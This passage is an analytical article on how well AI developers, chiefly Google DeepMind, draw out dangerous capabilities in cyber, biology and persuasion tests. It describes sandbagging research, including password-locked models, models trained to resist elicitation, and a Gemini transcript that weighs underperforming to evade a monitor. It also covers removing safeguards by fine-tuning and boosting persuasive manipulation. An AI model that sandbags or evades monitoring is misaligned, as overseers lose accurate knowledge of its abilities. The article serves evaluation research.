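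The same price cut makes testing cheaper, so a developer can keep up with this attacker by repeating the test with the same dollar budget, but not with the same number of tokens or steps. Google DeepMind kept the same 40-step limit from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Deep Think.

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. The budget would then depend on the model's results instead of a fixed price or number of steps. By this test, 50 million tokens would not yet have been enough for any of the ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks.

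## Fine-tuning, refusals and deliberate underperformance

More attempts and more tokens help only if the model has some chance of success on each try. Training can push that chance close to zero even when the model has the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes possessing an ability from exhibiting it. It defines a model as possessing an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask for a professional translation but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. If testers don't know a prompt that works, the ability is hidden from them.

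### Three ways to hide an ability

Training can leave a model with a hidden ability in at least three ways:

- The model may refuse. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a tester who asks for a working exploit may get a polite no.
- The task format may be unfamiliar. A model can know a lot about software flaws but have had little practice at working through a command line for hours.
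- The model may sandbag, or underperform on purpose. It might recognise a safety test and do badly to avoid restrictions or retraining.

Refusals are easy to spot in a transcript. Unfamiliarity with the format looks like clumsiness, and competent sandbagging looks like an honest failure.

Fine-tuning can expose all three. In supervised fine-tuning, testers show the model worked solutions and adjust its weights to make similar answers more likely. A few examples of compliance can reduce refusals, full solutions teach the format, and correct answers make a sandbagging model less likely to make deliberate mistakes. In reward-based training (reinforcement learning), the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Testers don't have to write solutions, but the model has to succeed occasionally for there to be anything to reinforce.

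### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

When Google compared several models on the system that scans new Chrome code for flaws, it left out competing models newer than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because they refused the tasks (Popa and Flynn, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*). If Google had counted each refusal as a failure, the newer models would have looked worse at finding flaws than Opus 4.6.

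OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mention such a version or give refusal rates. It calls the outside testers' results a "helpful baseline" for judging later safeguards, which suggests that they tested a model without all of its safeguards.

Refusals probably matter less in capture-the-flag challenges than in the biology and chemistry tests. Google DeepMind lets Gemini help with cybersecurity education, research and defence, and a hacking exercise on a practice machine may well pass as one of these. In the tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Gemini 3 Pro's answers to open-ended questions were accurate but consistently lacked the detail an attacker would need. The model may have been unable to give that detail, or it may have left it out to comply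 with Google DeepMind's safeguards, which accept answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. Running the same questions on a version of the model that doesn't refuse would show which explanation is right.

The same question arose with an earlier generation, Gemini 1.5. According to Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, and noted that the model refused more often than its predecessors. Customers of Google's cloud platform Vertex AI could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro with no restrictions on the training data. Bowen and colleagues thought this made the safeguards trivial to remove. An attacker could therefore get a less restricted model than the one in Google's published tests without stealing the weights.

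Bowen and colleagues want developers to report what a model can do before safeguards are added, how reliably it refuses afterwards, and how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. They regard OpenAI's report on its o1 model as a good precedent because it gives scores with and without safeguards. They credit Anthropic with testing a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but note that the company didn't specify how often that version refused. If the details are dangerous, they would let a company publish only whether the model crossed a threshold and give the rest to a government institute.

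They also ran a small test to show why both results matter. They estimated knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that models rarely refuse to answer. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o turn the questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with only 10–15% of the unsafe requests, but o1 scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. A tester who saw only the compliance rates would think the two models about equally safe, although someone who stole the weights would gain much more from o1.

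Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without refusals, and a specially made one is dangerous to store. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open Llama 3 models to be purely helpful and found that refusals fell sharply while chemistry scores held up. But fine-tuning can also make a model less capable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two models to have harmless quirks, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, and the models' scores on the hacking benchmark InterCode-CTF fell by around ten percentage points. A refusal-free variant could lose hacking ability in the same way, so testers should run the original model too and use the higher score.

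### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

Google trained the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash further to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities, and the result, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, is close to a natural experiment in fine-tuning. The training used OSV.dev, a Google database of more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software, and more than ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for automatically testing such software. The aim, according to Popa and Flynn, was to teach the model how security professionals work, including how to use their tools and read through millions of lines of code, and much of this teaching is training in the task format.

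Besides its lead on the Big Sleep team's test, the specialised model did significantly better than ordinary 3.5 Flash on the Chrome scanning system. Popa and Flynn give exact counts for a third test, on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. With a fixed number of calls to each model, they counted how many different confirmed issues each one found:

| Model | Different confirmed issues in V8 |
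|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 |

Fine-tuning raised the number of issues found by eight, or 17%, to 55. The other two models missed ten of those issues but found the remaining 45 between them. On V8, then, the ordinary model already had most of the ability, which anyone could have seen by running it with a good set-up.

The result on CyberGym, a benchmark of hundreds of real vulnerabilities, is weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. In that test, CodeMender could make up to five calls to the model, so the score combines the effects of the training, the agent and the extra calls. The scores of the larger models in the comparison also came from their own developers, who may have used different set-ups.

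Even in the Big Sleep comparison, some of the difference between the models may come from refusals rather than skill. Google ran 3.5 Flash Cyber without safety guardrails, but Popa and Flynn don't say whether it also turned them off for the ordinary Flash models.

In two hours of work outside benchmarks, the specialised model also found flaws in Google's public interfaces that would let an outsider run code on the company's systems, and a memory flaw in a sensitive service. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard protections. Popa and Flynn don't report what ordinary 3.5 Flash would have done in the same time.

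The case suggests that a base model tested without task fine-tuning can score well below what a determined owner of the weights would get. Few attackers could match Google's data and staff, but the OSV.dev vulnerability database is open to anyone, and a state agency has its own collection of vulnerabilities to train on. Google DeepMind could estimate the effect of fine-tuning with little extra work by running the base and fine-tuned models on its key skills benchmark with the same tools, attempts and guardrail settings. The announcement includes no such comparison.

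### Training a hacking agent on a small budget

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied the other extreme, an attacker with almost no money and no outside help. With eight hours of computing time on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36 in total, they tried to improve a hacking agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. They did not use a stronger model or human advice. They set aside 36 of 90 InterCode-CTF tasks as a final test.

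To fine-tune the agent, the researchers ran it once on each of the other 54 tasks and trained the model on its 33 successful attempts. After five passes through those examples, the model did better on the unseen tasks than before, whether it had one attempt or ten.

After ten training passes, the model did better on a single attempt at the training tasks but worse when it had many attempts. The extra training had made its attempts more alike, so repeating them added less. Because Google DeepMind counts one success as enough to solve a cyber challenge, an over-trained model could score lower than the original. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. In the V8 test, 3.5 Flash Cyber found a wider range of issues than its base model.

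The paper's best-known result, an improvement of more than 40% for under $36, came from letting the model read its last failed attempt, rewrite the task instructions and try again, without any fine-tuning. The baseline was a single attempt, with an average success rate of 58%, so part of the gain comes from having more tries. Fine-tuning was relatively expensive on this budget because the attacker first has to collect practice tasks and then check that the training helped. Wei and colleagues point out that fine-tuning becomes more attractive when a target allows only one attempt, since the attacker can do all the practising beforehand.

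### Password-locked models

Normally nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to hide abilities. The models learned to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Testers without the password see only the weak performance, but the researchers can use the password to check how much ability the testers recovered.

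Fine-tuning usually recovered most of the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject also restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

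The researchers had added the lock at the end of training, which might have made it easy to undo, so they also trained tiny models with the lock in place from the start. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations. The tiny models did only simple number puzzles, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model.

Reward-based training was less reliable. In one method, the researchers had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the locked ability in programming. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer.

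If a locked model gets one answer in 1,000 right, there is a 53% chance that a round of 640 answers will include no correct ones (0.999⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.53), leaving the method with only wrong answers to train on. Testers can avoid this by adding a few demonstrations first, even mediocre ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this combination often worked in fewer steps.

### When fine-tuning doesn't reveal the ability

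The quality of the demonstrations matters more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own full ability, however many examples they saw. The researchers note that this weakens the case for tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A developer testing the world's strongest model has no stronger model to provide demonstrations, so it needs human experts. If the model surpassed those experts, there would be no good demonstrations to train it on.

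Human solutions may also be poor examples for a model to learn from. On a task of explaining mistakes in code, models fine-tuned on correct reference explanations never did as well as they did with the password. This is probably because they had originally learned the task through reward-based training, which had led them to a better approach than copying the references.

Fine-tuning was much less dependable in a more recent experiment. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reused four test models that Hofstätter and colleagues had made for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Two are password-locked and two are "circuit-broken", a form of locking that disrupts the model's internal activity. Each pair has a base model and an instruction-tuned model, which was further trained to follow requests.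 The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each attempt to unlock the models, with the variation across five runs for methods that involved training.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
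| Fine-tuning of all weights | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |
| Lighter fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.7 | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 39.2 ± 5.8 |

Putting five examples in the prompt recovered far more of the password-locked models' hidden ability than full fine-tuning or LoRA did. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning worked well and the five examples worked badly. Testers who don't know how an ability became hidden can't predict which method will bring it out, so they should try several.

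The last row shows the method Niyigaba and colleagues developed. Attention heads are small parts of a language model that control which earlier words it draws on. The researchers compared which heads tend to be active together when a model answers honestly and when it underperforms. They picked the heads whose links to their usual group had weakened most and trained only those. On three of the four models, the results varied much less between runs than with ordinary fine-tuning.

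These results don't necessarily contradict those of Greenblatt and colleagues, because Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, the only format for which the earlier study needed hundreds of examples. But the results varied widely, with an average of 28% and a spread of 17 points, so a tester who fine-tunes only once could easily get an unlucky run and conclude that there was nothing to find.

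A model might also resist the training itself. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively. These models resisted reward-based training meant to draw out their abilities on biosecurity and AI research tasks, while performing as well as before on related tasks.

### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but real testers don't know whether a model has hidden capabilities. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, recreated that uncertainty in a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. A blue team had to identify those two without wrongly flagging the other three.

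The red team made both sandbaggers from Llama 3.3 70B and trained them to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its trigger was hard to notice. It did badly when the list of available tools was indented with the usual four spaces and worked normally when the indentation was two spaces. The three models that did not sandbag included Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with inactive layers added to make it look bigger.

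In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. Its judgement of a model counted as correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
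|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its first report named Cedar as the only model fit for release. The team had found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts because the model's mistakes were the kind a genuinely weaker model makes. It also mistook Yew's lack of ability for deliberate underperformance because it had expected a bigger model to do better.

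The blue team caught Cedar by fine-tuning it on one correct solution from a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, which raised its scores beyond what the password would have unlocked. The team ran out of time to try this on hacking tasks, so it missed Oak. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the trigger. The training had done more than undo the sandbagging, so the size of a gain doesn't show how much a model was sandbagging.

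Honest models sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised the honest model Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points, and the blue team wrongly took this as evidence of sandbagging. Such mistakes are a problem for detecting sandbagging, but they matter much less to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The developer needs to know what the model can do, and a higher score shows this whether the model had been sandbagging, struggling with the format or short of practice.

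Training the models not to refuse did not improve either sandbagger's performance, so testing a refusal-free variant doesn't protect against sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such training could accidentally cause sandbagging, if a model learns to stop refusing openly but gives poor answers instead.

The experiment has important limits. The final game had one blue team and two sandbaggers built on the same model, and the red team trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform. A model that decides for itself to sandbag might be easier to catch, because it may have to reason about its plan in writing. It might also be harder to get such a model to show its full ability, if it adapts to the testers' methods.

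### Google DeepMind's search for sandbagging

Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging by Gemini 3 Pro in every risk area. Staff also looked for sandbagging by reading transcripts in two areas, machine-learning research and misalignment. They found several transcripts in which the model clearly understood that it was in an artificial environment, but none in which it underperformed because of that.

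In an easier version of the Max Tokens challenge, the model guessed that the task was "likely a test" of whether it would change its own settings. Given a faulty calculator, it reasoned that a strange tool in "these environments" is usually there for a purpose, so it should perhaps accept the wrong answers. In both cases the model was trying to guess what the test's designers wanted, which could lower its score even though it isn't sandbagging.

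The model came closer to deliberate underperformance in a stealth challenge called Classifier Evasion. It had ordinary tasks and a secret goal, and a monitor would stop it if it looked suspicious too often. After two warnings, it considered holding back to avoid being stopped, and wrote, "Maybe I should 'sandbag' and just finish the primary tasks." It then decided that the secret goal mattered too much and carried on, because its instructions told it to succeed at all costs. Without that instruction, it might have held back.

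There are good reasons to take the negative result seriously. Google DeepMind checked whether Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning was readable and informative, and more than 99.8% of transcripts passed each check. With minor exceptions, the model's training rewards didn't depend on what the reasoning said, so training did little to encourage it to disguise that reasoning. Nobody had trained Gemini 3 Pro to hide its ability, whereas the red team had trained Cedar to do so. Taylor and colleagues themselves think current models would probably not get past basic monitoring.

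The checks for sandbagging are weakest in cyber and biology, where misuse matters most. Google DeepMind doesn't report that anyone read the transcripts from those tests for signs of sandbagging, and it doesn't describe how its automated checks work or whether they would catch a model known to sandbag. It could find out by training a Gemini model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password, running it through the same tests without the password, and seeing whether the checks flag it.

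Checks for sandbagging also miss abilities that stay hidden for more ordinary reasons. A model with too little practice at multi-stage attacks can fail all 13 v2 challenges without concealing its reasoning or underperforming on purpose. Fine-tuning on the test tasks could have exposed this, but the Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't describe any. Google DeepMind could have a professional solve one or two of the v2 challenges, train the model on those solutions and test it on the rest. If the score stayed at zero over several training runs, lack of practice would be a much less likely explanation for the failures.

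## Tests that depend on the skill of people: biology and persuasion

A program can check whether a model found the flag in a hacking exercise, but no program can reliably check whether instructions would help someone build a weapon or whether a conversation would change someone's mind, so tests of these abilities need people. Experts question the model and judge its answers, novices try to follow its advice in a laboratory, and members of the public discuss an issue with it. The score then depends on their skill as well as the model's. If an expert doesn't ask the right follow-up question, or a novice ignores a correct answer, the score understates what a better user could have got from the model. People are also slow and expensive, so testers can't make up for a weak user by running another 75 attempts overnight.

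### Questions about weapons

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro three kinds of internal test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The simplest used multiple-choice questions from outside benchmarks. Staff shuffled the answer options, asked each question several times and reported the share of correct answers. The model improved significantly on LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, with a notable gain on the questions about cloning (assembling pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria). It showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols.

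User skill hardly matters in multiple-choice tests of biology knowledge, but these tests also reveal the least. Google DeepMind treats the knowledge they cover as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so only a low score is informative. Low scores are now rare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public tests of this kind, though not on the Virology Capabilities Test.

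The second kind of test used open-ended questions, some of them in "static" exchanges of several turns. Presumably, "static" means that the testers wrote the follow-up questions in advance. If so, they couldn't adapt those questions to ask for a step that an answer had skipped. That could be another reason, besides the model's safeguards, why Gemini 3 Pro's answers lacked detail.

Expert red-teaming, the third kind, deals with this problem. Experts designed attack scenarios and divided them into stages, each with a short summary of what someone could learn from the internet alone. They tried to get the model to give a specified type of attacker more help than that. They found minimal benefit in all four areas, mostly time saved in gathering public information.

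Three months later, Google DeepMind reached the same verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro but described the model differently. It had called Gemini 3 Pro's information accurate and "occasionally actionable". In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, it called the information "highly accurate and actionable", though still not complete or new enough at critical stages. The newer result comes from Deep Think mode, and the card has no separate finding for the ordinary mode.

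### Missing details about the experts

For its cyber tests, Google DeepMind published the number of attempts and a list of tools. In its account of the weapons tests, it doesn't say how many experts took part, how many hours they spent, how many scenarios they worked through or whether they had any practice at prompting models. It also doesn't say whether the model could search the web or run software for analysing DNA sequences. A specialist who spends a month testing a model with such tools could reach a very different conclusion from one who spends an afternoon with the same model in a chat window.

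The same goes for the web summaries. Google DeepMind doesn't say who wrote them or how long the writers searched. If a biologist wrote them, comparing the model with them means assuming that an attacker can find and understand the literature as well as a biologist can, which makes the model's help look smaller.

Other developers' reports show that more detail is possible. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute rated Google DeepMind's account of its biological and chemical tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and Anthropic's account for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed. Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations, including a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. But Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, chose Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report as one of three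 with some of the most detailed documentation in spring 2025.

Google DeepMind writes more about the subject in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon. The chapter on these weapons has about five pages on whether the model reached the CCL and a section on whether it recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Unlike the cyber and manipulation chapters, it has no separate section on elicitation.

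### The wet-lab trial

Written answers can't show whether a beginner could carry out the work. For evidence on this, Google DeepMind considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, now called Active Site. The final paper is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that advised on the design but had no authority over it.

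The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the Gemini 2.5 series. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025. They got safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

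The five tasks were harmless versions of steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to practise measuring small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three of the middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

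The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

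Active Site says in its plain-language account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the main result gives it "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That is fair if "large" means at least a tripling of the odds of success, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group completed the tasks that the comparison lost most of its statistical power. For the three core tasks, the pooled model allows for an effect of up to 2.35 times, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 15%.

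### Were the users or the models at fault?

Hong and colleagues think participants may not have got the most out of the models. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but some people in the AI group then hardly used the models, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping between the second week and the eighth.

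Heavier users did no better at cell culture, which suggests that too little use wasn't the problem, though the estimate is imprecise. The authors say good results may take more prompting skill than people picked up in the training or the laboratory.

In the DNA-assembly task, the problem lay at least partly with the models, which often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but got them right about as often. A more skilled user might have caught some of these errors, or connected the model to software that checks sequences, as a tester would when building a scaffold. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with extra tools.

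This limits what the trial can show about later Gemini models. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models most clearly failed to help participants with cloning, the area in which Gemini 3 Pro made its notable gain on LAB-Bench. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the trial had used an earlier Gemini model. The trial usefully indicates how hard laboratory work is for beginners, but it is weak evidence of how much Gemini 3 Pro would help them.

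### Novices with a model against the model alone

Testers can separate the user's skill from the model's by giving the same questions to novices with a model and to the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with written and programming tasks. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The available models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

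Novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% when they could also use AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Experts without AI scored 22.2% on that test, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On several tests, however, novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
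|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

On the molecular biology test, the novices scored barely half as high as a model working alone. The model had only a plain prompt with no worked examples, so its score is also a lower bound. Some of the gap may come from novices choosing a weaker model, since they couldn't know which would do best. The rest comes from how they used the answers. Most tried to verify them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

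The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam may be inflated, because the questions are online and a few participants found them. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early as a result. If the lead is inflated, the evidence that novices can add something to a model's answers is weak.

In another test, a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. The AI group's advantage disappeared, and it scored 53.4% against the internet group's 58.2%. The researchers suspect this was because AI helps most with finding the right source, which participants no longer had to do. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain. Google DeepMind's web summaries may create the same problem. A red-team exercise that compares the model with a good summary of the web could find that the model offers little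 new, even if a real novice would never have found the material in the summary.

The two trials are consistent, because AI can help people answer questions about laboratory work without helping them much with the work itself, which depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. But a trial with novices is a poor way to measure a model's ability to do the written parts of an attack. For those parts, Google DeepMind could let the model work through each stage alone, with search and sequence-analysis tools, and have experts mark the result. It could reserve human trials for the physical steps and give participants much more practice with the model first.

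### The persuasion study

A persuasion test has no written part that a model can complete alone, because it measures a change in another person. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Framework in September 2025, with a CCL for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts.

To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Of these, 421 discussed an assigned topic with a chatbot and 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Participants gave a number for the strength and direction of their opinion before and after. The researchers also recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

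The chatbot's elicitation consisted of a prompt that told the model to persuade the person to adopt a particular position and gave it a set of optional manipulative techniques. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had a significantly greater effect than the flashcards on most measures. Neither came near the alert threshold, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, Google DeepMind reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 on the measures of belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 29% of chatbot users changed their minds if 10% of flashcard readers did, or about 78% if 50% of readers did. The practical importance of the ratio therefore depends on the rate among flashcard readers, but the card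 gives neither that rate nor the alert threshold.

The study was also too small to rule out a moderate improvement between models. Google DeepMind's description doesn't make clear whether 421 people talked to each model or were split between the two. If half of the people who talked to the older model changed their minds, a study with 421 people per model would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 10 percentage points. With an equal split, the increase would have to be about 14 points for the same chance of detection. Either way, the study would probably have missed an increase of five points.

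### What a better-equipped persuader could add

When a test uses a single prompt, the result depends on the prompt writer's theory of persuasion as well as on the model. This prompt was based on the theory that manipulative techniques work, which Google DeepMind's own results give some reason to doubt. In a separate test, Google DeepMind counted how often its models used manipulative cues. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without instructions to persuade, but Google DeepMind saw no sign that this made it more effective. A prompt that told the model to rely on evidence, or to find out first what the person cared about, might have worked better.

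Trying more prompts is expensive when each one needs a few hundred new participants. It would be cheaper to screen prompts on simulated users, which Google DeepMind already uses to count manipulative cues, and then test the best two or three on people. A chatbot playing a voter may change its stated view for different reasons than a real voter would, but the screening could at least weed out prompts that make the model preachy or repetitive.

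A motivated actor could also go beyond prompting. A study like this one measures how far each conversation moved the person's opinion. With enough of these conversations, the actor could fine-tune a model on the ones that worked, or train a second model to predict which reply will be most persuasive. The main model could then write ten replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect.

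Even a poor predictor of persuasiveness would help. Suppose the persuasive effect of a model's replies follows a bell curve. Picking the best of ten with perfect foresight would give a reply about 1.5 standard deviations above average. With a predictor whose scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effect, the gain would still be almost half a standard deviation per reply. Testing would be needed to show whether such gains add up over a conversation. The published account of the Gemini 3 Pro study includes no fine-tuned model and no selection among replies, so it doesn't provide that evidence.

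The study also differs from real persuasion in ways that may exaggerate the danger. Participants had agreed to take part and had a reason to finish the conversation, whereas a stranger online can close the window. The published results don't show whether the changes in opinion lasted. However, the CCL covers influence "over the course of interactions with the model", and a campaign could return to the same person for months with a record of everything they had said. The odds ratio of 3.6 is a reasonable estimate of what one prompt achieves in one sitting, but it probably understates the effect of a system that a well-funded team could build.

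The manipulation chapter in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report has about 11 pages on whether the model reached the CCL, while the whole manipulation section for Gemini 3 Pro took up about three. The Argon report's separate section on elicitation is less than a page long.

### Are real attackers unskilled too?

Weak users arguably make these tests realistic. Most people who might want to build a biological weapon are not biologists or expert prompt writers, so a trial with beginners may show how much the model would really help them. This is a good argument when the threat is a lone beginner. The wet-lab trial also made the work easier in some ways, by giving participants a working laboratory and materials, simplifying the cloning, and letting them do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

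The reply fits an older version of Google DeepMind's rules better than the version the company applied to Gemini 3 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the AI Agent Index, the CCL described significant help to a "low-resourced actor". By November 2025, Google DeepMind had changed this to "low to medium resourced actors". A group with moderate resources could recruit someone with laboratory training, pay a programmer to connect the model to sequence-analysis software, and practise for much longer than eight weeks. The trial's participants weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help.

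Training also seems to change how much the model helps, since the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro saw benefits mainly for technically trained users. A trained person can spot a wrong answer and may need help with only one or two steps. A trial of beginners gives little evidence of how much the model would help trained people, whom the CCL covers.

The reply hardly applies to manipulation. The CCL is about what the model can do and sets no limit on the attacker's resources. The organisations most likely to attempt large-scale persuasion, such as state propaganda agencies, can hire professionals to write prompts and train models.

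The obvious next step in biology is a trial with skilled users. In the discussion of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one contributor suggests recruiting about 100 experts, ideally from a narrow group such as researchers two to five years past their doctorates, and randomly assigning them to work with or without AI. Such a trial would better match the upper end of Google DeepMind's range, but 100 people may be too few. If half of the experts succeeded without AI, a trial with 50 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 77%.

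## Whether the safety margin covers the elicitation gap

Google DeepMind leaves some margin for error when it uses uncertain test results to decide whether to release a model. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how much of the model's ability the tests missed.

### From a score to a verdict

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer review. Staff, with outside experts where needed, judge how near the model is to the CCL, and the company draws up a response plan. If the evidence is good enough, the company concludes that the model has not reached the CCL. Otherwise, it classes the model as one it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly.

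Much depends on the reviewers' judgment. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the policy doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

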